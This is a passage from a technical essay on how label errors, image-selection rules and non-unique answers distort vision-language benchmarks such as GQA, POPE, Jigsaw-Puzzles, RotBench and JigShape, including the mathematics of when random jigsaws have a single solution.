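| Problem | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym or broader term gets no credit | 9.1% | "Who is holding the bat?" has the answer "batter", so "batsman" is wrong |
| Several answers are reasonable | 7.0% | "Which place is it?" has the answer "road", so "street" is wrong |
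| The recorded answer is wrong | 6.7% | A white door and a green logo have "the same color" |
| The question fits more than one object | 5.8% | Two people are standing in front of the cabinets |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3% | "Does the marker look narrow?" when no marker can be seen |
| Singular or plural gets no credit | 1.0% | One woman is wearing the dress, but the answer is "women" |

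If no question has two of these problems, about a third of the sample is affected. Only 6.7% of the answers are plainly false, though, and a model can still get many of the other affected questions right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much the wording problems lowered scores by giving credit for similar words. The score of LXMERT, a leading model of the time, then rose from 60.06% to 64.55%. This scoring was somewhat generous, since it also accepted "player" for "batter".

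General-purpose models may lose more points than LXMERT did for wording answers differently from GQA, because LXMERT was trained on GQA and could learn that the dataset's answer for a person with a bat is "batter". The people in Hudson and Manning's study also had help with wording, since the interface suggested similar answers from GQA's list of 1,878 as they typed.

The false answers seem to come mostly from scene graphs that don't match the photographs, not from the functional programs. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) relies on the fact that running a question's program on the correct scene graph always gives the recorded answer. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) changed one object, attribute or relation in each of a set of GQA questions and used the scene graphs to work out the new answers.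 People did 4 percentage points worse on the changed questions, and 3.5 of those points came from objects that were in the photo but not in the graph, or in the graph but not in the photo.

A high score can also be misleading if a system has access to the labels. In *WINE*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a program the object names, boxes and relations from GQA's scene graphs, but not the colors or materials. This was enough to determine the answer to 670 of their 10,509 questions, and the program got all 670 right. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had only the photo and the question, was marked wrong on 174 of them. Some of those 174 are surely the model's mistakes, but in others the annotators may have misread the photo. The program's perfect score doesn't help separate the two, because its answers come from the same labels as the answer key.

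Tests that aren't generated automatically also have faulty answer keys. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned-up collection of 33 test sets for vision-language models, discarded up to 42% of the items in one set because the answers were wrong or ambiguous or the images were too blurry.

### POPE and its missing broccoli

POPE, a widely used test from 2023, measures how often models report objects that are not in the image. Its only template is "Is there a ___ in the image?", and the answers come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose annotators were supposed to mark 80 kinds of object wherever they appeared. POPE is good for studying label errors because synonyms aren't a problem and anyone can check an answer by looking at the photograph.

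The usual version has 500 photographs with six questions each. For the three "yes" questions, the program picks objects that COCO's annotators marked. For the three "no" questions, it picks from the kinds of object they did not mark, in one of three ways:

- **Random:** any three of them.
- **Popular:** the three that are most common in the collection.
- **Adversarial:** the three that most often appear together with the objects in the photo. For a photo with a marked keyboard, this might be a mouse.

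Each way gives a subset of 3,000 questions. The 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three.

Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on whether each object was there, was not there, or was a matter of definition:

| Recorded answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
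| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers involve lookalikes. COCO's annotators marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" answers involve things that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions that the annotators applied inconsistently, such as whether "bear" includes teddy bears.

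The "yes" questions have more errors because each one depends on a single label. If the annotator mistook parsley for broccoli and the program asks about broccoli, the recorded answer is wrong. A "no" question is much less likely to be affected by a labeling mistake. Suppose a photo has labels for five of the 80 kinds of object and the annotators overlooked a sixth. A program that picks at random from the 75 unmarked kinds will pick the overlooked one 1.3% of the time. The "no" questions in the popular and adversarial subsets are harder for models, but their recorded answers are also wrong more often than with random picks, because they ask about objects that are more likely to be in the photo.

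### How the corrections changed the ranking

POPE ranks models by their F1 score, which combines two kinds of mistake:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of times the model correctly answers "yes", $FP$ the number of times it answers "yes" when the recorded answer is "no", and $FN$ the number of times it answers "no" when the recorded answer is "yes". Correct "no" answers don't appear in the formula.

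Neuhaus and Hein reversed the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. These are some of the results, averaged over the three subsets:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Share of "yes" replies on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 46.0% |
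| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 43.7% |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth even though its score rose, because the scores of more cautious models rose more. InternVL2.5-78B had answered "no" to 254 of the 1,500 "yes" questions. After the corrections, an average of 78 such misses remained. In most of the other cases, the object was absent or its presence was debatable, but POPE had marked the "no" answers wrong.

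InternVL2.5-26B had benefited from the same errors. It answered "yes" to 1,402 of the 1,500 questions marked "yes" in the answer key. But about 140 of those questions were about objects that were not in the photo, so a model that made no mistakes would have answered "yes" to at most 1,360. InternVL2.5-26B must have received credit for at least 42 objects that two people, looking carefully, agreed were not there. The model may have made some of the same mistakes as the annotators, perhaps including the one about the parsley. A model could therefore get a higher score on POPE by repeating errors in the answer key.

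Label errors don't always change rankings this much. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and found 40% more objects, partly by marking the members of crowds one by one. Object detectors' scores changed, but their ranking stayed largely the same. POPE's ranking changed more, probably in part because its top ten models were within 1.3 points of each other, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

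Penquitt and colleagues also found that missing labels are by far the most common error in COCO. This is compatible with the different pattern in POPE, because they counted individual objects, while POPE's questions are only about whether an image contains at least one object of a given kind. If an annotator marked three people in a crowd and missed ten, the labels still give the right answer to "Is there a person in the image?"

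### Labels or alterations?

Existing labels let a program generate questions about what is in a photograph, which it cannot do by only cutting or rotating the image. But the test also inherits every mistake the annotators made, and generating more questions from the same photographs doesn't remove those mistakes. GQA's full set has about 200 questions per photograph, so one wrong label can make many of the answers wrong. These errors also don't average out like random noise, since POPE's wrong "yes" answers consistently favored models that answer "yes" more readily.

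Answers that follow from how a question is constructed don't pass on annotators' mistakes, but this method covers a much narrower range of questions. Jigsaw-Puzzles has five tasks, while GQA has 117 groups of questions.

An answer key with 5% or 10% errors is good enough for comparing models that are 30 points apart. When models are only one or two points apart, as on POPE, someone has to check the labels before the ranking can be trusted.

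## Which photographs qualify, and who decides?

A program can cut any photograph into quarters and record the right order, but not every photograph makes a usable puzzle. Nobody could reorder the quarters of a picture that shows only fog, for example. Test makers therefore set construction rules, which are conditions that a photograph must meet before a program makes test items from it. For Jigsaw-Puzzles, Lyu and colleagues started with about 3.3 million images and kept 1,100.

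### From billions of images to 1,100

The collection is Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, which Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Their software went through more than 5 billion images on English webpages, along with each image's alt text, a short description in the page's code. It kept only JPEG files with both sides longer than 400 pixels and the longer side at most twice the shorter, and dropped images that triggered a pornography or profanity detector. These image checks removed over 65% of the candidates, and only 0.2% passed all the checks on images and text.

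In one of the later checks, an image classifier listed what it recognized in each image, and the software dropped the image if nothing on the list matched the alt text. A photograph of something the classifier couldn't recognize therefore had little chance of getting into CC3M, or into a vision test built from it.

Lyu and colleagues applied further limits, including a minimum resolution and a limit on the aspect ratio (the ratio of width to height). This left about 10,000 candidates, or 0.3% of CC3M. They don't give the limits. It is hard to see how size and shape alone could rule out 99.7% of a collection that Sharma and colleagues had already filtered for both, so there were probably other criteria, or a random sample. Two experts then looked through the candidates and kept about 11% of them, using five rules:

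1. No explicit or violent content.
2. No blurred, low-resolution or visually ambiguous images.
3. Clear meaning and spatial structure.
4. No image whose pieces have several valid arrangements.
5. No misaligned images, and no visual elements that become too small after cropping.

None of the rules requires a photograph. CC3M evidently includes drawings, since a captioning model that Sharma and colleagues trained on it described one picture as "a cartoon businessman asking for help". Lyu and colleagues call their final set "real-world images", so the experts presumably also removed drawings.

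### How automatic was it?

Two people selected the photographs for the Jigsaw-Puzzles benchmark, and the questions were generated automatically. Lyu and colleagues describe their construction pipeline as "fully automated", which fits only the question generation. On the benchmark's download page, *Jigsaw-Puzzles Dataset* (2025), they call the images "carefully curated", which fits the selection of photographs.

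Lyu and colleagues write that the experts refined the rules while reviewing the images, so they may have judged early photographs by different rules from later ones. The experts reviewed the pool "iteratively", which suggests that they went back over at least some of their decisions.

The distinction matters most for expanding the test. Lyu and colleagues point out that any natural image that satisfies the construction rules can become a puzzle, but someone has to check whether it does. If the experts kept the same share as before, they would have to look through another 10,000 photographs to add another 1,100.

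CC3M is a better example of full automation. Its pipeline needs no human intervention after setup, as Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) note in *Conceptual 12M*. They loosened some of its filters, for example by allowing an image's longer side to be 2.5 times the shorter, and ran it again. This produced 12.4 million images, but more of the captions didn't fit their images.

### Which rules could a program apply?

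A program could apply the first rule and part of the second almost as written, given a cutoff. For example, *mOSCAR* (2024), a large collection of web documents, counts an image as explicit if a nudity detector gives any of its sensitive categories a probability above 0.5. Violence would need a separate detector. The remaining requirements need judgment, but a builder could replace each with something measurable. The last column of this table contains suggestions, with illustrative cutoffs, and is not part of the benchmark:

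| Requirement | Can a program apply it? | Suggested stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit or violent content | Yes, with a cutoff | Not needed |
| Not blurred or low-resolution | Yes, with cutoffs for sharpness and size | Not needed |
| Not visually ambiguous | No | At least 8 of 10 people name the same main subject |
| Clear meaning | No | CLIP rates the image and its caption as similar enough |
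| Spatial structure | No | An object detector finds something in at least three of the four quarters |
| One valid arrangement | No | No other order matches the colors along the cuts nearly as well |
| Not misaligned | No | Horizons and walls are within 5 degrees of level or upright |
| No overly small elements | No | The largest object in each piece fills at least 5% of it |

The stand-in for "misaligned" is suitable only if the word means "tilted". It could also mean a badly placed crop, so a builder would first have to settle which meaning applies.

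Any stand-in needs checking against human decisions. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) does this for CLIP similarity, used there to find photographs relevant to particular statements about cultures. The researchers judged the images for 200 statements by hand, then chose a cutoff of 23. Of the images above the cutoff, 92% were relevant (precision), and the cutoff kept 96% of all the relevant images (recall).

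The same method could do worse on the Jigsaw-Puzzles candidates, because so few of them are acceptable. Suppose a filter keeps 96% of the acceptable photographs and 5% of the others. Given 10,000 candidates, 1,100 of them acceptable, it would keep 1,056 acceptable photographs and 445 unacceptable ones. Its precision would be only 70%, so someone would still have to look through the results.

Response time is another possible measure. *How hard can it be?* (2017) rates the difficulty of 11,540 photographs by how long people took to decide whether each contained a given kind of object. Slow responses might identify photographs with ambiguous content or tiny elements, but removing every photograph that drew slow responses would also make the test easier.

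A model could decide which photographs qualify by applying the rules as worded. For *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a set of Arabic AI models, the developers removed low-quality, irrelevant, explicit and violent images from their training data, using information that software had generated while captioning the images, and kept about 37%. Using a model to select photographs is less suitable for a test, because the model might reject photographs it can't interpret, and other models would probably struggle with many of the same ones.

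### Selection in RotBench and JigShape

For RotBench, Niu and colleagues drew 300 photographs from Spatial-MM, an existing set for testing spatial reasoning. One annotator accepted those with clear signs of which way was up, such as a standing person, and was supposed to discard those without any. The annotator flagged 27 photographs as doubtful. Three evaluators then answered the rotation question for each of the 27 in all four orientations, and Niu and colleagues rejected any photograph on which at least two evaluators made a mistake.

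Only two photographs failed, and Niu and colleagues drew two more to replace them. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the first annotator discarded no photographs outright, but Niu and colleagues show one that was discarded this way.

The smaller set of 50 consists of the 25 flagged photographs that passed and 25 new ones with similarly subtle cues. Niu and colleagues count 350 images in RotBench, but 25 are in both sets, so it has 325 different photographs.

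The second stage has an advantage over the rules of Jigsaw-Puzzles because anyone can repeat it by counting wrong answers, without having to agree on what "ambiguous" means. Lyu and colleagues could have used a similar procedure for their fourth rule by having three people solve each puzzle.

JigShape uses far more photographs, and Li and colleagues don't report any rule for rejecting individual ones. They chose three sources for their high resolution, since a 16×16 puzzle divides the picture into 256 pieces:

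| Source | Photographs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | 900 | Natural scenes, about 2K resolution |
| DIV8K | 1,500 | Up to 8K resolution |
| Unsplash | 21,342 | Landscapes, architecture, objects and abstract patterns |

All 23,742 photographs became puzzles at all four grid sizes. Li and colleagues rely on the shapes of the pieces as well as the picture to make only one arrangement valid, so they can include abstract patterns that might break the third rule of Jigsaw-Puzzles. But the selection happened earlier, because about 90% of the photographs come from Unsplash, a website for high-quality photography where people don't usually upload blurry or badly framed pictures.

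### How selection changes the scores

Some selection is necessary because an item that nobody could answer doesn't measure a model's ability. But removing such items also raises human accuracy. In Jigsaw-Puzzles, three people scored 96.36% on 220 of the chosen photographs. Their accuracy on the roughly 8,900 rejected photographs is unknown. If it were 70%, for example, their accuracy on all the candidate photographs would be about 73%.

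In RotBench, the three evaluators who decided on the doubtful photographs also provided the human score for the smaller set, which averages 98.5%. They had judged 52 photographs and rejected two. Even if they had been wrong about every copy of those two, their accuracy on all 52 would have been 94.7%, so this stage of selection raised the score by at most four points. However, all three were computer science students, and one was an author who had also done the first round of selection, so they were not typical test-takers.

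Selection can also make a test harder. GPT-4o averaged 70% on RotBench's main set and 64.5% on the smaller one, where the cues are subtler. On upright photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 87%. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on both sets, at 41% and 42.5%. These comparisons are rough because the smaller set has only 50 photographs.

A much larger experiment comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a collection for testing whether models can name what a photograph shows. At least ten crowdworkers looked at each candidate photograph and chose whether to select it as an example of a given category. The share who did so is called the selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then built three test sets of 10,000 photographs from the same pool and removed mislabeled photographs by hand:

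| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in model accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, yet the models' average accuracy varied by 14 points. These were older image classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for vision-language models solving puzzles. But the result shows how much a score can depend on which correctly labeled photographs someone picks. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the original test and the new set that matched it, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

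It is less clear whether selection widens the gap between people and models. Photographs that are easy for people also tend to be easy for models, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out exceptions. People may easily confirm that a photograph of several objects includes a dog, while a model has trouble with the picture. Recht and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a test that uses tiny images, people did about equally well on the original images and the new ones that were hardest for models. The experts who chose the Jigsaw-Puzzles photographs could therefore have raised human and model accuracy by different amounts.

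Selection also narrows the range of scenes. The third and fifth rules of Jigsaw-Puzzles make it hard for photographs of open sea, blank walls or distant crowds to qualify. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that filtering by consensus tends to exclude unusual examples. Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall score of 77.14% is therefore its accuracy on photographs that two experts considered clear and solvable, and could be quite different for photographs in general.

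### What a builder should publish

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse. About three quarters of the papers didn't discuss the limitations of their data collection, and papers about web-scraped datasets often left out the selection criteria. Lyu and colleagues do list their rules, but they don't give thresholds, rejection counts or a measure of how often the experts agreed.

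Thresholds are easy to report. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), for example, kept only images with both sides at least 1,024 pixels long and the shorter side at least two thirds as long as the longer one. This left 39,149,128 images, and later filters reduced them to 19,055,277. Anyone with the same source images could repeat the first filter exactly.

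A builder should also count the rejections for each rule. *MONET* (2026), a large set of training images, gives rejection counts for individual websites, including 225,389 images from one Shutterstock address, or 0.19% of the pool. For Jigsaw-Puzzles, these counts would show whether the experts rejected most of the 8,900 photographs for blur or for small elements. Removing blurry photographs probably has little effect on what the test measures, but removing photographs with small elements makes the puzzles easier. Since a photograph can break several rules, the builder should either count it under each one or report the order in which the reviewers applied the rules.

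To measure agreement, two reviewers have to judge the same photographs separately before discussing them. The share of identical decisions can be misleading when they reject most of the photographs. If each kept a random 11%, they would still agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of the photographs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 90% observed agreement, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

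Finally, a builder could release a random sample of the rejected photographs, where licenses allow, and make items from them in the same way. Testing people and models on those items would directly measure how much the selection changed the scores.

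## When does a question have exactly one right answer?

Lyu and colleagues say that every question in Jigsaw-Puzzles has "a unique deterministic answer", which combines two separate claims. The answer is deterministic as long as the program records one definite answer, which is easy because the program did the shuffling itself. But the answer is unique only if the images shown to the model support no other, and that depends on the photograph.

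A beach photo cut into quarters might have only cloudless sky in both upper quarters, a rowing boat in the lower left and a dune in the lower right. A model can work out that the sky belongs at the top, but not which piece of sky goes on the left. The program still records only one order as correct. In Order Generation, where the model writes out the order itself, a model that understood the scene perfectly would score 50% on photos like this.

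Multiple-choice options hide most of the problem. Order Restoration draws its three distractors from the 23 wrong orders, so the order with the two pieces of sky swapped is among them only 13% of the time (3 in 23). Otherwise, the recorded order is the only sensible option.

Whether there is exactly one right answer also depends on the type of question. In Connection Verification, the test-taker sees two of the quarters and has to say how they were connected. If both are pieces of sky, the answer is "side by side" whichever was on the left. If one is a piece of sky and the other is the boat, the sky could have been directly above the boat or diagonally across from it, so two answers fit. Four of the six possible pairs are ambiguous in this way.

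In the earlier notation, the program applies a random change $\theta$ to a photograph $I$ and records $g(\theta)$. The recorded answer is not unique if there is another change $\theta'$ and an equally plausible photograph $I'$ for which

$$T_{\theta'}(I') = T_\theta(I) \quad \text{but} \quad g(\theta') \neq g(\theta)$$

For the beach photo, $I'$ is the same beach with the two pieces of sky swapped.

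### Changes that nobody can see

In Anomaly Detection, the program may mirror one quarter of the photograph. If that quarter is cloudless sky, the result looks the same as the original. The recorded answer is still "mirrored, top left", so a model that reports no change gets no credit.

*Spatial-SSRL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar task to train models. A program flips one patch of a photograph, choosing horizontal or vertical with equal probability, and the model has to name the patch and the direction. The paper describes no check for symmetric patches. Neither flip would be visible in a patch of plain sky, so the model couldn't identify the patch or the direction from the photograph.

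In another task, the solver chooses which of four candidates fills a gap in a photo. The distractors are altered versions of the missing piece, such as the piece rotated by 90 degrees, an enlargement of its center, or a wider view that includes its surroundings. They make the task harder when the photo shows a street, but if the gap is in a clear sky, all four candidates can be identical, so the question has no single right answer.

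Liu and colleagues were more careful with depth. One task asks the model to order three marked regions by distance from the camera, using photographs with a measured distance for every pixel. To keep the order unambiguous, the distances within a region must differ by less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a gap of more than 0.05 between one region and the next. CLEVR's generator spaces its objects apart for the same reason. A comparable rule for flips would require the flipped patch to differ from the original by some minimum amount.

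A photograph can also lack a clear upright direction, which is why Niu and colleagues excluded a tabletop seen from directly above from RotBench. They kept a borderline photograph of a blank projector screen above some couches on a patio, because the couches show which way is up. The screen alone would not, since a projector screen can hang from a cable, stand on the ground or be attached to a wall.

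### The case against straight cuts

Li and colleagues illustrate their objection to straight cuts with a 3×3 puzzle of a landscape that has three interchangeable pieces of sky. These pieces can be arranged in six ways, but only one counts as correct in the answer key. A perfect solver would get the whole puzzle right one time in six and place seven of the nine pieces correctly on average. The score would therefore reflect both reasoning errors and arbitrary choices in the answer key.

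Jigsaw-Puzzles (Lyu and colleagues) has been listed among the tests that don't guarantee a unique answer. This is fair, because its rule against photographs that allow more than one right answer depends on two people noticing every case.

JigShape changes the shape of the pieces instead of filtering the photographs. A piece of sky then fits only where its tabs and blanks match those of its neighbors. Li and colleagues say the shapes and the picture together give every puzzle exactly one solution.

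Their 500 straight-cut comparison puzzles are all 4×4, because they consider straight-cut puzzles ambiguous on larger grids. But their own example of an ambiguous puzzle is 3×3, with larger pieces than a 4×4 puzzle has. So some of the 500 are probably ambiguous too, and models would lose points on those no matter how well they reason.

### Sixteen edge patterns

An interior piece has four edges, each a tab or a blank, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. An 8×8 puzzle has 36 interior pieces, so some of them must share a pattern. Since all the tabs in a puzzle have the same size and position, a solver can swap those pieces without breaking any edge rule.

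The 36 pieces allow the fewest swaps if they are spread as evenly as possible, with three pieces in each of four patterns and two in each of the other twelve. Even then, the number of arrangements that obey every edge rule is at least

$$(3!)^4 \times (2!)^{12} = 5{,}308{,}416$$

The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Grid | Interior pieces | Arrangements that fit by shape |
|---|---|---|
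| 4×4 | 4 | at least 1 |
| 8×8 | 36 | at least 5.3 million |
| 12×12 | 100 | more than 10⁴⁹ |
| 16×16 | 196 | more than 10¹⁴³ |

The 4×4 puzzles don't guarantee a single right answer either. Counting all the ways to assign tabs and blanks shows that about 59% of random 4×4 layouts contain at least two pieces that can be swapped, either in the interior or along the same side.

Shape alone therefore can't give these puzzles a unique solution, so uniqueness also depends on the picture. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to a 12×12 example that the picture distinguishes pieces with identical edges.

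In some photographs, the picture doesn't distinguish between pieces with the same pattern. For example, overexposure can turn part of the sky pure white. Among any 17 completely white interior pieces, at least two must share one of the 16 patterns, so they are identical except for their numbers. Seventeen pieces make up 27% of an 8×8 puzzle but only 7% of a 16×16 puzzle. With five white pieces, the chance of an identical pair is about 50% if the patterns are independent.

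### What a solver can prove

Li and colleagues tested whether the puzzles have unique solutions with a conventional puzzle-solving program. It uses the flat edges to list which pieces could go in each position, then fills the grid row by row, checking each piece against the neighbors already in place. If no piece fits, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. The program solved all 500 test puzzles of each size, and the researchers conclude that every puzzle in JigShape has a unique solution.

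Finding one solution does not show that it is the only one. For example, $x = 3$ solves $x^2 = 9$, but so does $x = -3$. The jigsaw solver was also certain to succeed given enough time, because the pieces came from a complete picture and so had at least one valid arrangement.

The solver used only the shapes, so it could not distinguish the original arrangement from the other 10¹⁴³ that fit in a 16×16 puzzle. The reported 100% accuracy therefore probably means that it always found some arrangement that fits. If it always found the original, something besides the shapes must have helped, such as trying the pieces in their original order.

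A real uniqueness check would rule out the recorded arrangement and run the solver again to look for a second solution. If the solver tried every possibility without finding one, the recorded arrangement would be unique. If it found one, the builder could discard the puzzle or accept both answers. For the shapes alone, the second search would be very short, since swapping any two pieces with the same pattern gives another solution.

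Including the picture is harder, because two pieces can match more or less well. Programs that solve ordinary square puzzles score each possible pair of neighbors. For example, the measure used in *Multi-Phase Relaxation Labeling for Square Jigsaw Puzzle Solving* (2023) compares the color changes across a cut with the changes expected there. A checker could swap each pair of pieces with the same edge pattern in turn and flag the puzzle if any swap hardly worsens the match along the cuts. This takes little compute, because an 8×8 puzzle has on average about 39 such pairs in its interior and a 16×16 puzzle about 1,200.

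Blank pieces cause trouble for these solvers too. *Multi-Phase Relaxation Labeling for Square Jigsaw Puzzle Solving* describes "constant pieces", which are a single color and come mostly from overexposed sky. They match each other perfectly, so it is hard for the solver to settle on a position for each one.

Testing two pieces at a time would still miss some puzzles with several solutions, because a group of pieces might fit together in a completely different way even if no two are alike. The mathematics of random jigsaws shows that this is common under some conditions.

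### How many kinds of edge are enough?

In 2015, Mossel and Ross asked how many types of edge a jigsaw needs before its pieces fit together in only one way. In their model, a puzzle has $n \times n$ pieces with no picture on them. Each edge gets one of $q$ types at random, and only matching edges fit together. The results below hold "with high probability", meaning the chance that they hold approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

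*Shotgun edge assembly of random jigsaw puzzles* (Martinsson, 2018) describes two senses in which a puzzle can have only one solution. A puzzle has a unique vertex assembly if every piece has only one possible position. It has a unique edge assembly if every solution has the same pattern of edges, though identical pieces may trade places. In both cases, rotating the whole puzzle doesn't count as a different solution.

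JigShape numbers its pieces and checks the position of each number, so it needs a unique vertex assembly. If the scoring program compared finished pictures instead, swapping two identical white pieces would not change the score, and a unique edge assembly would be enough.

*Unique reconstruction threshold for random jigsaw puzzles* (Nenadov, Pfister and Steger, 2016) proves that, with high probability, a puzzle has several solutions if $q$ grows more slowly than $n$, and only one if $q$ is at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The paper uses the stricter meaning of "unique" and lets the solver rotate the pieces.

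The first half of their result follows from the same reasoning as the well-known birthday problem. With $q$ types of edge, a piece can have $q^4$ patterns. There are about $n^4/2$ pairs of pieces, and each pair matches with a probability of about $1/q^4$, so the expected number of identical pairs is roughly

$$\frac{n^4}{2q^4}$$

For a 100×100 puzzle, this gives about 310 identical pairs with 20 types of edge and practically none with 1,000. Neighboring pieces share an edge, so their patterns aren't independent. Nenadov and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only every other piece, like the black squares of a chessboard.

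Later papers narrowed the gap and showed that the required number of types is proportional to $n$. Balister, Bollobás and Narayanan (2017), in *Reconstructing random jigsaws*, studied pieces with a fixed orientation, as in JigShape. Martinsson (2017), in *A linear threshold for uniqueness of solutions to random jigsaw puzzles*, allowed rotation and also covered pieces with tabs and blanks. Both use the more lenient meaning of "unique":

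| Source | Can pieces rotate? | Several solutions if | One solution if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balister and colleagues | No | $2 \le q \le n/\sqrt{e} \approx 0.61n$ | $q \ge 10^{40}n$ |
| Martinsson | Yes | $2 \le q \le 2n/\sqrt{e} \approx 1.21n$ | $q \ge (2+\varepsilon)n$ |

The factor of 10⁴⁰ comes from the method of proof. Balister and colleagues believe the true threshold is $n/\sqrt{e}$, and Martinsson conjectures it is $2n/\sqrt{e}$ if pieces can rotate. The exact threshold was still open in November 2026, according to *Shotgun Assembly of the Non-Uniform Labeled Lattice Model* (Gaudio, Guan and Jin, 2026).

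The $\sqrt{e}$ comes from estimating how many arrangements of random pieces would fit by luck. There are $(n^2)!$ ways to place the pieces and $4^{n^2}$ ways to rotate them. A finished puzzle has $2n(n-1)$ places where two pieces touch, and each of these matches with probability $1/q$. Martinsson multiplies the number of placements, the number of rotations and the probability that all the touching edges match. For a large puzzle, the expected number of solutions is roughly

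$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{e}} \cdot \frac{n}{q}\right)^{2n^2}$$

The exponent is so large that the result is enormous if the value in brackets is above 1 and almost zero if it is below 1. The value in brackets equals 1 when $q = 2n/\sqrt{e}$. Without rotation, the factor $4^{n^2}$ disappears, which halves this threshold for $q$.

JigShape has two types of edge. With upright pieces, the conjectured threshold for a unique solution is 2.4 edge types for a 4×4 puzzle, 4.9 for 8×8, 7.3 for 12×12 and 9.7 for 16×16, so JigShape is below the threshold at all four sizes. These figures are only rough guides, because the theorems are about very large puzzles and the model leaves out the flat outer edges that make JigShape easier to solve.

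The counting argument that Balister and colleagues use for their lower bound also works for small puzzles with flat edges. Imagine putting the loose pieces of each possible puzzle in a box. If two different puzzles produce the same box, nobody can tell from the pieces which one it was. An 8×8 JigShape puzzle has 112 shared edges and therefore 2¹¹², or about 5.2 × 10³³, possible layouts. The number of different boxes is at most

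$$\binom{51}{15} \times \binom{13}{6}^4 \times 4^4 \approx 7.1 \times 10^{27}$$

The three factors count the possible sets of 36 interior pieces, each with one of 16 patterns; of six pieces on each of the four sides, each with one of eight patterns; and of four corner pieces, each with one of four patterns. An 8×8 puzzle has over 700,000 times as many layouts as possible sets of pieces, so at most one layout in 700,000 has a unique solution by shape, even if swapping identical pieces doesn't count as a different solution.

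Martinsson also points out that when $q$ is proportional to $n$ but below the threshold, there is a real chance that no two pieces are identical, yet the puzzle almost always has several solutions. A uniqueness check therefore has to test more than swaps of two pieces.

Proving that a puzzle has no second solution can take far too long. Even finding one solution is NP-complete for general puzzles of this kind, so no known method is fast in every case. Eternity II, a commercial puzzle from 2007, has 256 square pieces in a 16×16 grid and 22 edge colors besides the gray border. Its makers offered $2 million for the first complete solution, but Martinsson reports that nobody had found one when the competition ended in 2010. JigShape's largest puzzles also have 256 pieces.

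### What the picture adds

In a jigsaw made from a photograph, the colors along a cut act like additional types of edge. If a solver can distinguish five kinds of coloring, combining them with tabs and blanks gives ten types, just above the conjectured threshold for a 16×16 puzzle. A detailed photograph has far more than five. The pieces of a 16×16 JigShape puzzle are roughly 200 pixels wide, and where a cut runs through a crowd or a bookshelf, probably only one edge in the puzzle continues the picture correctly.

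The random model assumes that all types are equally common and that each edge gets its type independently. Photographs violate these assumptions because plain areas cluster together. A 10×10 block of white pieces in the sky is effectively a separate puzzle with only two types of edge, and a detailed bookshelf elsewhere in the photo doesn't help solve it. A puzzle can therefore have more than enough detail on average and still lack a unique solution.

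Gaudio and colleagues studied uneven colors in a related problem. The task is to reconstruct a grid of randomly colored cells from all of its small square windows, without knowing where each window came from. They proved that for large grids this is almost always impossible if the windows contain fewer cells than a certain limit, which is inversely proportional to the entropy of the colors:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

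Here $\pi_i$ is the share of cells with color $i$. Entropy is highest when all colors are equally common. A two-color grid that is 90% white has less than half the entropy of one that is half white, so its limit is about 2.1 times as many cells. Gaudio and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that windows above the limit are large enough. Jigsaw pieces don't overlap as these windows do, but photographs with less varied colors probably need larger pieces too.

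A model can also use what a piece shows to work out where it goes. Sky usually belongs above the ground, so the model can put a piece of sky near the top even if all its edges are plain.

Two pieces can be interchangeable to a person but not to a program. A clear sky often gets slightly paler toward the horizon, so a program that reads exact pixel values might be able to order patches that look identical to a person. Random camera noise also makes every patch different, but it doesn't continue across a cut, so it gives no clue about which patches belong together.

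### People as a check on ambiguity

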